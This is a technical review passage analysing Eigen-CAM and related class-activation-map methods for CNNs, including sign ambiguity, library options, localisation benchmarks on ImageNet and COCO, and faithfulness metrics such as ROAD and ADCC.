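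Gradients that vary over positions only partly remove the limit. In the earlier example of a head without pooling, channel 1 had weights of +1 at the top left and −1 at the top right, so its products are 6 and −2. If this were the only channel, the two positions would get opposite signs in the map, as they should. But reversing both weights would give the same map up to sign, so the map doesn't show which position supports the class.

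Part of the missing information is still in v1. The first component contributes σ1(v1·1)u1 to HiResCAM, so choosing the sign of v1 that gives its entries a positive sum makes the map's sign match its contribution to the logit. For the weights (−1, 1), this gives v1 = (1, 0) and the map (−0.75, −0.75, 0, 0), which correctly marks the grass as evidence against "bird". Negating the score leaves v1 unchanged and flips the map's sign, so the two sides of a binary decision become distinguishable. The rule can't recover the bird, which lies in the second component. The heatmap would be blank after the library removes negative values.

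Another fix is to set negative products to zero before the decomposition, which would give (0, 0, 0.5, 0) here. The library's GradCAMElementWise method similarly removes negative products before summing the channels. But a position can then look important even if its negative products outweigh its positive ones.

### The eigen_smooth option

Other methods in the library offer the same substitution through an option called eigen_smooth. In both AiTLAS and the copy of the base class on Hugging Face, turning this option on replaces the sum of the weighted channels with their first component map.

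The library's PyPI page describes the option as a way to remove noise and make maps fit objects better. The option removes everything outside the first component, which may be noise or a second object. It doesn't average neighbouring patches, as smoothing usually does. The library's other option, aug_smooth, runs the method on flipped and brightened or darkened copies of the image and averages the results, which takes six times as long.

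Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, even in a network like VGG-16 whose gradients vary over positions, so the sign of that weight has no effect on the map when eigen_smooth is on. For the grass-and-bird photograph with weights (−1, 1), Grad-CAM shows the bird, but turning on eigen_smooth without centring gives the map of the grass or its negative. A user who expects a tidier version of the Grad-CAM map may get a map of the evidence against the class.

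Grad-CAM with the eigen_smooth option is the same as EigenGradCAM when the gradients are constant over positions. HiResCAM with the option is the same as EigenGradCAM on any network, because both take the first component of the same products of gradients and activations. The HiResCAM class on Hugging Face prints a warning about faithfulness when the user turns on eigen_smooth, but the shared base class applies the option without a warning.

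### Absolute gradients for segmentation

Seg-Eigen-CAM, the variant by Chung and Ying, removes the sign of the gradients on purpose. They designed it for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. To explain a region, they add up the scores of the chosen class over its pixels and compute the gradient of this sum. They then decompose

|G| ⊙ A,

project onto the first singular vector, and flip the map if its most negative value is larger in size than its most positive one. Their reason for the absolute value is that a strongly negative gradient also marks a feature that matters to the output. This is true of importance in general, but a heatmap labelled "bird" usually leads people to expect support for the bird.

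Taking the absolute value of the gradients makes no difference if each channel's gradients keep one sign over the image, even if their size varies. In that case |G| ⊙ A is P with some columns flipped, so by the flipping argument the two matrices give the same map up to sign. Chung and Ying tested both versions, and the results differed by at most 0.03 in any of 36 object categories. They suspect that their metric misses the benefit of the absolute value. Another explanation is that most channels' gradients keep one sign, in which case the absolute value would bring little benefit.

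The tests used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of annotated everyday scenes. For each image, the class to explain was the one that covered the most pixels. After removing images without labels and categories with too few examples, 4,411 images remained. Chung and Ying ran three pretrained segmentation networks, all built on ResNet-50, and compared four methods:

- Eigen-CAM.
- Seg-Grad-CAM, which is Grad-CAM with the summed scores of a region in place of a class's logit.
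- Seg-XRes-CAM, which pools the gradients over small windows instead of the whole grid. With a window of one position it equals HiResCAM followed by a ReLU, and with a window as large as the grid it corresponds to Grad-CAM.
- Seg-Eigen-CAM.

They kept the parts of the image where a map was above zero, masked the rest, and ran the network again. The Dice score measures how well the new segmentation matches the original. It is twice the area the two share, divided by the sum of their areas. A second metric, "Preserved Effectiveness", divides the Dice score by the fraction of the image kept. A third, for which lower is better, measures the relative increase in the network's uncertainty about each pixel when the input contains only the highlighted region and the target object.

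| | Eigen-CAM | Seg-Grad-CAM | Seg-XRes-CAM | Seg-Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, DeepLabV3 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Dice, PSPNet | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Dice, BiSeNetV1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Image kept, DeepLabV3 | 50% | 46% | 69% | 18% |
| Image kept, PSPNet | 49% | 68% | 69% | 20% |
| Image kept, BiSeNetV1 | 39% | 30% | 51% | 16% |
| Preserved Effectiveness, DeepLabV3 | 1.19 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 5.34 |
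| Preserved Effectiveness, PSPNet | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 5.01 |
| Preserved Effectiveness, BiSeNetV1 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 4.38 |
| Rise in uncertainty, DeepLabV3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Rise in uncertainty, PSPNet | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Rise in uncertainty, BiSeNetV1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Seg-XRes-CAM preserves the segmentation best on all three networks, but it keeps half to two thirds of the image. Seg-Eigen-CAM keeps less than a third as much and loses 0.05 to 0.12 in Dice score. On one image, it kept only 3% of the area and still reached a Dice score of 0.87.

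Seg-Eigen-CAM's large lead in Preserved Effectiveness is harder to interpret. Keeping the whole image would give a Dice score of 1 and a Preserved Effectiveness of 1, so the values near 1.2 are hardly better than no explanation. But because the metric divides the Dice score by the area kept, it can also reward a poor map for being tiny. A map that keeps 1% of the image and reaches a Dice score of 0.1 would score 10, about twice Seg-Eigen-CAM's average. Chung and Ying warn that the metric is informative only when the Dice score is high enough. The threshold of zero also penalises methods with weak responses across the background, because even the faintest positive value counts as part of the explanation.

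The sign correction may account for most of the improvement over Eigen-CAM. It raised the Dice score in 35 of the 36 categories, for example from 0.44 to 0.84 for zebras, and lowered it only for dining tables. The average, weighted by the number of images in each category, rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Eigen-CAM scored 0.49 and 0.47 on the two networks where Seg-Eigen-CAM reached 0.69, so the gradients seem to add about 0.05 to 0.07 and the sign correction about 0.15. A direct test would apply the same correction to Eigen-CAM, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

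In the paper's illustration of an uncorrected map, the person has strong negative values and the background has weak positive ones. An uncentred matrix without negative entries can't produce mixed signs, so either the code centred the products, as the popular implementation does, or the layer had negative activations. In both cases, flipping the map's sign to make the value with the largest magnitude positive assumes that the strongest response belongs to the object.

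### Several components, weighted by their effect

*Decom-CAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also decomposes the products of gradients and activations, but keeps several components. It enlarges each component map to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The first map is an uncentred EigenGradCAM map. In the paper's pictures, separate components highlight details such as a cat's ear or the red cross on a hospital ship, and a few components contain most of the squared size of P.

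To combine the maps, the method runs the network again. For each map, it makes a copy of the image that is sharp where the map is bright and blurred elsewhere, and records the copy's score for the predicted class. It subtracts the score of a fully blurred image, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted maps. The subtraction has no effect on the weights, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the softmax.

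This step can recover the sign information that the decomposition loses. In the bird example with weights (−1, 1), one component map shows the grass and the other shows the bird. Suppose that blurred areas activate nothing and the score is the logit. The copy showing only the grass then scores −1.5, and the copy showing only the bird scores 0.5. The softmax gives the maps weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so the final map is (0.12, 0.12, 0.88, 0), which is brightest on the bird. If the score is a probability instead, two scores differ by at most 1, so one weight can be at most e ≈ 2.7 times another. Misleading components then keep more influence.

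Recovering the bird still depends on each component's sign, which is arbitrary, and *Decom-CAM* gives no rule for choosing it. If the software returned the bird component with its sign flipped, the rescaled map would be (1, 1, 0, 1). If the grass component was not flipped, neither map would highlight the bird, and no choice of positive weights could make the combined map highlight it.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They used the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the object's annotated box. They also measured insertion and deletion. Insertion returns pixels to the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and the class's probability should rise quickly. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, and the probability should fall quickly. For these two tests they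 used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, excluded those the model misclassified, and averaged over groups of images with different levels of accuracy.

| | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decom-CAM | 86.9% | 52.7% | 12.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 85.7% | 48.2% | 11.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.9% | 47.6% | 12.8% |
| Score-CAM | 67.3% | 44.5% | 15.1% |
| Ablation-CAM | 48.3% | 37.8% | 17.0% |

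Decom-CAM leads clearly on insertion and narrowly in the pointing game, but Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, is better on deletion. The methods' insertion scores are closer together on the groups that the model classified more accurately. The comparison includes neither Eigen-CAM nor EigenGradCAM, so it doesn't separate the benefit of decomposing P from that of weighting the maps by extra runs of the network.

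### Which regions drive a principal component?

Despite its similar name, PCA-Grad-CAM uses gradients to explain a principal component, rather than using a principal component to make a map. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, developed it for networks in which principal component analysis compresses the output of a fully connected layer before it goes to a separate classifier.

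The analysis runs over the training images rather than over the patches of one image. Each image gives one list of features q, and its value on component b is

z_b = v_b·(q − m),

where m is the average list and v_b is the component's direction. PCA-Grad-CAM then applies Grad-CAM to z_b as if it were a class's logit: it differentiates z_b with respect to A, adds up each channel's gradients over the positions, and uses the totals as channel weights. There is no final ReLU. Omae and Takahashi split the map into a positive part, for regions that raise the component, and a negative part, for regions that lower it.

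The sign of v_b is arbitrary here too, but this does little harm. Flipping it swaps the two parts in every image, because the analysis happens once for the whole dataset. The user can find out what each part means by looking at a few examples.

In their experiments, Omae and Takahashi kept the convolutional layers of VGG-16 fixed and trained only new fully connected layers. On a set of dog and cat photographs, the positive part of the first component's map fell on cats' faces and the negative part on dogs' faces. The method can therefore separate the two sides of a binary contrast, which EigenGradCAM can't do without a rule for the sign. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, the sky around aeroplanes lowered the first component, while the aeroplanes raised the second. They point out that these maps describe the effect of small changes, so a strong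 positive part doesn't imply that the component's value is positive.

Omae and Takahashi also ran insertion and deletion tests on six datasets, using the value of the first component as the score and a random order of pixels as the baseline. All eight maps beat the random order on insertion. For the dog and cat photographs, the positive part had a median of 0.837, against 0.601 for the random order. On deletion, three of the eight were not significantly better than random: the one for CIFAR-10 and both for chest X-rays. Omae and Takahashi suggest that in those cases the map marks regions that are enough to produce the component's value, but that other regions can produce it too. Random order is a weak baseline, so the tests show that the maps contain information about the component, but not how they compare with other explanation methods.

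## How well do the maps locate objects?

The main evidence for Eigen-CAM is a test of weakly supervised localisation, in which a classifier trained on image labels but no bounding boxes has to locate objects. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM beat all earlier methods on four of five networks. Much of that lead probably comes from a difference in scoring.

The test converts a heatmap into a box by keeping every position above a threshold and drawing the tightest box around the largest connected region. The box is correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

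Changing only the threshold can change whether a box counts as correct. In the four-position example with a dog at the top left and a cat at the bottom left, the uncentred Eigen-CAM map is (5.8, 2.2, 2.2, 0.4), which rescales to (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0). A threshold of 15% keeps every position except the bottom right, and the tightest box around those three is the whole image. That box's intersection over union with the dog's box is 0.25, so it counts as wrong. A threshold of 40% keeps only the dog's position, so the resulting box matches the dog's box exactly.

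### The ImageNet experiment

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and five networks trained on that dataset. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 255 and set the threshold between 5% and 15% of the maximum, depending on the network. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
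| Eigen-CAM | 53.02 | 47.67 | 46.28 | 55.07 | 55.26 |
| CNN Fixations | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 56.72 | 54.31 |
| CAM | 67.19 | 57.20 | 60.09 | 55.37 | 48.34 |
| Gradients at the pixels | 65.17 | 61.12 | 61.31 | 67.49 | 57.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 75.29 | 64.84 |
| cMWP | 72.31 | 64.18 | 69.25 | 64.97 | 65.94 |

(cMWP sends probabilities instead of gradients back through the network.)

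Eigen-CAM leads the best rival by about 12 points on AlexNet, 11 on GoogLeNet and 7.5 on VGG-16. On DenseNet-121 the lead is only 0.3 points, although the paper's text claims an improvement of 2.7%. No rival's DenseNet-121 figure is 2.7 points above Eigen-CAM's. On ResNet-101, CAM is almost 7 points better than Eigen-CAM, and CNN Fixations is 1 point better.

The figures for the other methods come from *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017). Bany Muhammad and Yeasin say they copied all of them except Grad-CAM's, but the Grad-CAM row also matches the earlier paper. Only the Eigen-CAM row is new, so the comparison is valid only if the two papers measured the same thing.

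Mopuri and colleagues used the published thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM, and tuned the one for cMWP on a separate set of images. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin don't explain how they chose theirs. If they picked the values that gave the best boxes on the validation images, they tuned the method on the same images they used to test it.

The CAM and Grad-CAM rows show how much such details matter. On GoogLeNet, DenseNet and ResNet, Grad-CAM is CAM with the negative values removed, so both maps should have the same positive values up to scale. Yet Grad-CAM's error rate is 14 points higher on GoogLeNet, 20 on DenseNet-121 and 16.5 on ResNet-101. The difference must come from the threshold, the rescaling, the choice of layer or some other processing step. Each of these gaps is larger than Eigen-CAM's biggest lead.

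The CAM figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 come from versions of the networks retrained with a different head. These versions classify less accurately than the originals, by 8.5% for AlexNet and 2.2% for VGG-16. Mopuri and colleagues mark the two figures with an asterisk and call them not comparable, but the table in *Eigen-CAM* omits the asterisk.

### What happens to misclassified images

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin write that earlier methods computed the overlap "for the correct predictions only", while theirs covers the whole validation set. Their statement can be read in two ways, with opposite implications.

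If the earlier figures leave out the images that the network misclassified, the other methods were probably scored on easier photographs than Eigen-CAM was, and the table would understate Eigen-CAM's lead. If the earlier figures count every misclassified image as an error, the table overstates the lead, because the classification head's mistakes count against the other methods but not against Eigen-CAM.

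*CNN Fixations* counts a result as correct only if the network predicts the right label and the box overlaps the object enough. The competing methods therefore got no credit for misclassified images, however good the box was.

Eigen-CAM probably did not have to meet the same condition, although the table's caption mentions "top-1 recognition prediction". AlexNet classifies roughly 57% of these images correctly, and Eigen-CAM's boxes are right on 47% of all images. If a correct label were also required, the boxes would have to be right on more than 80% of the correctly classified images. The best competing method on AlexNet is right on about 61% of them.

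One can estimate what the condition costs from experiments by Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), lists the accuracy of CAM on ImageNet with and without the requirement of a correct label:

| | VGG-16 with pooling | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
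| Correct label and correct box | 45.5% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Correct box for the true class | 61.1% | 65.3% | 64.2% |

Dropping the condition raises the score by 12 to 17 points. Eigen-CAM's leads on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are smaller than the gains for related networks in this table, and its lead on DenseNet-121 is negligible. AlexNet misclassifies more images than the other networks, so the condition should lower the scores of competing methods even more there. With equal scoring, Eigen-CAM would probably lose its lead on all four networks and fall further behind CAM on ResNet-101. Only a new run with one scoring rule, one set of networks and one way of choosing thresholds could confirm this.

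### A box in the middle of every picture

Choe and colleagues included a baseline that uses no network. It places the same round blob, brightest at the centre, on every image, so it always produces the same centred box. On ImageNet this box was correct for 52.5% of the images. Eigen-CAM's accuracy in the original experiment ranged from 44.7% on ResNet-101 to 53.7% on GoogLeNet, and it beat the baseline on only one of five networks. The comparison is rough, because the baseline used whichever threshold gave the best result over the test images. But the baseline's score shows that a method can be correct on about half of the benchmark without using the content of the images.

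Large objects are part of the reason. A box around the whole image has an intersection over union equal to the fraction of the image that the annotated box covers, so it counts as correct whenever the annotated box fills at least half the image. Low thresholds such as 5% tend to produce large boxes, which are often correct on photographs like these.

The baseline was a small part of a wider critique by Choe and colleagues, who prove that image labels alone can't always determine where an object ends. In their example, a photograph of a duck shows the duck's feet and the water around it. Many photographs of ducks contain water but hide the feet, so water is the better predictor of "duck". If a map scores each patch by how strongly it predicts the class, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Researchers who want good boxes must then get information about location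 from another source, and many had done this without saying so, for instance by choosing settings that gave good boxes on the test images.

To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues gave each one the same small set of annotated images for tuning and scored it at its best threshold. Under these rules, five methods published as improvements on CAM hardly improved on it. CAM averaged 63.5% on ImageNet over three networks, and the best of the five averaged 63.8%. A simple model trained directly on the tuning images, ten per class, reached 66.3%. The extended version of the paper also used another dataset to test several methods that trace gradients back to the pixels, and CAM beat all of them. Neither version tested Eigen-CAM.

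Part of this critique applies less to Eigen-CAM than to the methods it was aimed at, which change how the network is trained and have several settings to tune. Eigen-CAM works on an existing network, and the user chooses only a layer and a threshold. However, the threshold did vary in the original experiment.

Researchers have only partly adopted the critique. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) write in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that some recent work still uses the test set for tuning. They also object to Choe and colleagues' protocol because it takes the best threshold from the annotated test boxes, which a user wouldn't have, and because its tuning set for ImageNet required boxes on 10,000 images. They instead let an existing program propose boxes on the tuning images and use those to set the threshold. This gave accuracy close to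 what they got with human annotations.

*Region-CAM* (2025) still reports a score that requires both the correct class and the correct box. This requirement is less of a problem there than in the Eigen-CAM table, because every method is scored this way on the same VGG-16 network. The paper also reports results over a range of thresholds.

### Face masks

*HayCAM* (Ornek and Ceylan, 2022), a later paper whose comparison includes Eigen-CAM, avoids the label condition by measuring overlap directly. Ornek and Ceylan trained a ResNet-18 on 18,400 photographs to tell faces with masks from faces without them, reaching 96.58% accuracy. They then drew boxes from the heatmaps of 160 test images and averaged their intersection over union with hand-drawn boxes.

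| | Average intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.247 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.339 |
| HayCAM | 0.349 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.169 for Grad-CAM.)

Eigen-CAM clearly beats both gradient methods here. The setting suits it, because a network trained only to detect masks is likely to respond strongly to them, and a close-up of a face contains few competing objects. Even so, all four averages are well below 0.5, the usual minimum for counting a box as correct.

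Ornek and Ceylan propose HayCAM, which centres the activations, keeps the first 19 principal components instead of one, and applies the class weights from the final layer. They argue that reducing 512 channels to one component loses information about the class. This is true, but the 19 strongest components are not necessarily the ones that matter most to the class.

It is unclear from the description how 512 class weights apply to 19 components. Presumably, HayCAM computes the CAM and keeps only the part that lies in those components. ResNet-18 has 49 positions in its last layer, so at most 48 components remain after centring. Keeping all 48 would give the CAM minus its average over the image. If this reading is right, HayCAM differs from Grad-CAM only in dropping up to 29 weak components and subtracting the average. The subtraction may account for some of the improvement. If the code removes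 negative values before it draws the box, subtracting the average leaves a smaller bright region, which fits a small object better.

HayCAM's overall lead over Eigen-CAM is only 0.01. The paper gives individual results for 21 of the 160 images, and HayCAM scores higher on all of them, by 0.047 on average. Its average lead on the other 139 images must therefore be less than 0.005, so the 18 extra components and the class weights add almost nothing on most of this test set.

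### Several targets in one picture

Most ImageNet photographs have one labelled class, which hides Eigen-CAM's inability to distinguish between classes. This limit appears when a test targets different objects in the same image. If an image contains k annotated objects whose boxes don't overlap, and each is the target in turn, Eigen-CAM's unchanging map can score at most 1/k in the pointing game, because its brightest pixel can lie in only one box. Tests based on boxes have nearly the same limit. A single predicted box can't have an intersection over union above 0.5 with each of two separate objects, because more than half of its area would have to lie in each.

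Selvaraju and colleagues used a version of the pointing game that would put Eigen-CAM at a further disadvantage. They computed maps for a network's five most likely classes and allowed a method to reject a class if its map's maximum was too low. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and cMWP 60.30%. An Eigen-CAM map has the same maximum for all five classes, so the method would have to accept or reject all of them together.

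CLIP, which matches images with text, raises the same difficulty because its user can ask for anything a phrase can describe, such as a dog wearing a shirt or the eye of a cat. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DecomCAM*, test localisation of whole objects and their parts on CLIP. They conclude that Eigen-CAM and EigenGradCAM don't reliably explain a specific target. For Eigen-CAM, this follows from the formula, which doesn't use the text.

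### Why it spread among users of object detectors

Eigen-CAM is popular with users of YOLO, a family of detectors that find and classify all the objects in an image in one pass. To make a Grad-CAM map, a user must first choose which output to differentiate. The choice is obvious for a classifier, which has one logit per class. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, however, YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes, each with its own class scores, and a later step discards the weak ones and the duplicates. The user must decide which of these candidates to explain.

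The software is often an obstacle as well. *Yolov5的类激活图*, a Chinese tutorial for pytorch-grad-cam, recommends a method without gradients because most detection frameworks don't support computing them. It says the library normally needs three things for a new kind of network: a function that puts the activations on a grid, a target to explain, and a layer. YOLOv5's activations are already on a grid and Eigen-CAM doesn't use a target, so the user only has to choose a layer. The tutorial uses the second-to-last layer because the last one outputs the detections.

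YOLOv5 detects objects on three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The layer used for the heatmap, just before the last, feeds only the coarsest grid, which is meant for large objects. The heatmap may therefore miss a small object that the detector found on a finer grid.

The software is the only obstacle to using gradients on object detectors, because the class score of a chosen candidate box is a differentiable function of the activations. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) computes Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and two related maps for detectors. Another approach avoids gradients by running the detector on thousands of altered copies of the image, which is slow. Eigen-CAM is much easier to use than either, but it gives one map for the whole image. If a detector finds five cars and a pedestrian, the map can't show which regions led it to detect the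 pedestrian.

Some user guides claim more than this. Datature's tutorial for YOLOv8 says that Eigen-CAM can produce heatmaps for every class the model knows. Users can change an index in its code to see other maps, but the index selects a singular vector, and the third singular vector has no connection with the third class. The tutorial also calls red spots on an object's distinctive features "a great indicator that your model is learning correctly", but a detector with a well-trained trunk and a broken head could produce the same spots.

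The case for Eigen-CAM on detectors seems to rest mostly on example pictures. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation for the pytorch-grad-cam library, lists detection among the library's uses and suggests a layer for the Faster R-CNN detector, but it gives no measured results for Eigen-CAM. The closest measurements are Chung and Ying's on segmentation networks, where Eigen-CAM preserved the original output worst of the four methods. The map is still useful for diagnosing missed objects. If it is bright on an object that the detector missed, the trunk responded to something there, and the fault may lie in a later step. A dark region is less informative, because the object may appear in another component or on another grid.

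### Why a good box doesn't make a faithful map

The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes localisation tests as a way to check whether a map highlights the target object. A faithful map, however, has to highlight what the model's output depends on, which may include areas outside the object and exclude parts of it.

A map can locate objects well without showing anything about the network's decision, as the centred blob does on half of ImageNet. Eigen-CAM's score is equally independent of the decision. Its error rate on VGG-16 would remain exactly 47.67% if the fully connected layers had random weights, because the method doesn't use those layers.

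Conversely, a faithful map can fail the test. If a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, and the head fills a fifth of the dog's box, a map that highlights exactly the head has an intersection over union of 0.2 and counts as wrong. If a classifier recognises ducks by the water, a faithful map highlights the water instead of the duck, which reveals the kind of classifier error that people use heatmaps to find. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* raises the same concern about detectors, which may use evidence from outside the box they draw.

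Localisation can get worse during training while classification is still improving. On photographs of birds, Murtaza and colleagues found that the maps usually located the bird best early in training, whereas classification accuracy peaked later. As a network learns to tell similar species apart, it may come to rely on a few distinctive details, so a map that reflects its decision would cover less of the bird.

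## How do the maps fare in tests of faithfulness?

Faithfulness tests compare a map with the network's behaviour instead of with annotated boxes. They measure how a class's score changes when the regions that the map marks are removed from the image or are the only ones kept. For the predicted class on photographs of one object, Eigen-CAM scores nearly as well as Grad-CAM. This is limited evidence of faithfulness, because removing the regions marked by almost any map that covers the main object would lower the class's score.

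### Removing and restoring parts of an image

The simplest test uses one altered copy of the image. It either hides the highlighted region, which should lower the network's confidence a lot, or hides everything else, which should lower it only a little. Average Drop, a common measure of the second kind, multiplies each pixel by the map's value there and records the relative fall in the class's probability, counting a rise as zero. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score, since it leaves the image unchanged.

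Yang and colleagues tested Decom-CAM with deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image step by step, starting with the brightest on the map, and insertion restores them in the same order. The score is the area under the curve of the class's probability, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the map is faithful.

A small example shows what the curves can detect. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with its body at the top left, its head at the top right and nothing below. Channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to folded ears, so the rows of A are (6, 0), (3, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The network then applies average pooling and a linear layer with weights (1, 2) for "collie" and (1, −2) for "Groenendael". The logits are 3.25 and 1.25, which gives "collie" a probability of 0.88. Fur adds the same amount to both logits, so the choice of breed depends entirely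 on the ears.

The uncentred Eigen-CAM map is (5.9, 3.3, 0, 0), which is brightest on the body. The CAM for "collie" is (6, 7, 0, 0), which is brightest on the head. If a removed position activates nothing, the probability of "collie" changes as follows:

| Positions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Eigen-CAM | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deletion, CAM | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
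| Insertion, Eigen-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Insertion, CAM | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The two maps differ only at the first step. After two steps, both have removed or restored the whole dog, including the ears. A test that hides half the image would therefore give both maps the same score, although only the CAM ranks the decisive feature first. Smaller steps can reveal this difference, but on a coarse 7 × 7 grid even one cell can contain much more than the decisive detail.

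### Why a map can pass with any head

Eigen-CAM can also do well in a deletion test for a reason that has nothing to do with the trained head. With average pooling and one linear layer, setting row aᵢ to zero lowers a class's logit by (aᵢ·w)/N. If the first component dominates, aᵢ is close to tᵢv1, where tᵢ is the Eigen-CAM value at that position. The logit then falls by about

tᵢ (v1·w)/N.

This holds for any weights w. If the class with the highest logit has a positive v1·w, deleting positions in Eigen-CAM's order removes the largest contributions to that class first, even if the head's weights are random. A good deletion score on such an image shows that the trunk concentrated its activation in one place, which leaves any head little else to use.

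Images with several objects are a harder test. In the earlier photograph of a dog and a cat, the network predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.88. Eigen-CAM is brightest on the dog's corner, and removing that corner raises the probability of "cat" above 0.99. Removing the cat's corner, where the CAM for "cat" is brightest, lowers it to about 0.01. The test can therefore show that a map does not depend on the class, provided the image contains evidence for competing classes in different places.

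### Remove and Debias

Deletion also produces photographs with grey patches, which look unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patches rather than the missing information. The outline of the patches can also reveal the object they hide. One solution is to train a new network on the altered images, a method called remove and retrain (ROAR), but this takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one that produced the maps.

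Remove and Debias (ROAD) keeps the original network and fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between image features, chose it over insertion and deletion because of the artefacts they introduce, and over ROAR because of the cost. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the most relevant 20% of the pixels, fill them in and record the probability of the class.
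2. Do the same with the least relevant 20%.
3. Subtract the first probability from the second.
4. Repeat at 40%, 60% and 80%, and average the four differences.

A faithful map should score high, because removing what it marks as important does more damage than removing the rest. In the collie example, with one, two and three positions removed, the CAM scores 0.38 and Eigen-CAM scores 0.13. Deletion alone would show a smaller gap, since it doesn't use the last case, in which only the dog's head remains and the network still predicts "collie".

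Papers use the name ROAD for slightly different calculations. *MetaCAM* divides the difference by 2. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes only the most important pixels, at 25%, 50% and 75%, and *H-Sets* also removes only the most important ones. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

The version with both orders is especially useful for Eigen-CAM because its score depends on the map's sign. Inverting a map turns its most relevant pixels into its least relevant ones, so the two probabilities swap and the score changes sign. Apart from random noise and ties between equally bright pixels, the size of the score stays the same. In the example, the inverted Eigen-CAM map scores −0.13.

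An average over many images can hide this effect. If the software returns the wrong sign for a fraction q of the images, regardless of their content, the average score is 1 − 2q times what it would be with correct signs. If a quarter of the signs are wrong, for example, the average is halved. A low average for centred Eigen-CAM maps can therefore mean that the first component is irrelevant to the class or that some maps are inverted. The scores of individual images help to distinguish these cases, because inverted maps of relevant components have clearly negative scores.

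When pytorch-grad-cam clips a map's negative values to zero, those positions become tied, and the map no longer determines the order in which ROAD removes them. Inverting the map before clipping therefore doesn't simply reverse the order. Measuring both signs properly requires ranking the unclipped values.

ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, not how bright they are. Domeniconi and colleagues raised a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which makes its faint areas much brighter without changing their order. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71. A heatmap with a good score may therefore be bright almost everywhere and fail to direct a user to the right place.

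### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so it is hard to find out which of these measures is best. Domeniconi and colleagues made artificial images for which the correct map is known by placing circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help with the classification. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

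The researchers applied ten explanation methods, not including Eigen-CAM, to ResNet-18, VGG-11 and two newer networks. They checked whether each metric gave high scores to the maps that matched the shapes. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts. Average Drop correlated least with the reference score on both datasets, while ROAD correlated much more strongly.

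Adding further criteria doesn't necessarily repair Average Drop. ADCC takes the harmonic mean of three numbers:

- 1 minus the Average Drop;
- 1 minus the map's average brightness;
- coherency, the correlation between the original map and a new map of the image after the original has masked it.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested ADCC with an uninformative map that equals 0.5 at every pixel except two. The map only darkens the picture, so the network can still recognise it. If the network's confidence doesn't fall and the coherency is perfect, the ADCC score is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the map's ADCC score was comparable to those of real methods, but its ROAD score was low. They propose replacing Average Drop with ROAD in the formula and call the result ARCC. Unlike ROAD alone, ARCC penalised the brightened Grad-CAM++ map, whose score fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

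These validations barely test class discrimination. If a picture contains only one shape, a map of that shape can match the reference perfectly without using any class information. Coherency has the same limitation and may even favour Eigen-CAM, because masking an image with the map of its strongest pattern usually leaves that pattern the strongest. One part of the FunnyBirds score does test class discrimination, by checking whether a map moves to the right features when the target class changes. Eigen-CAM can't pass this check because its map is the same for every target class.

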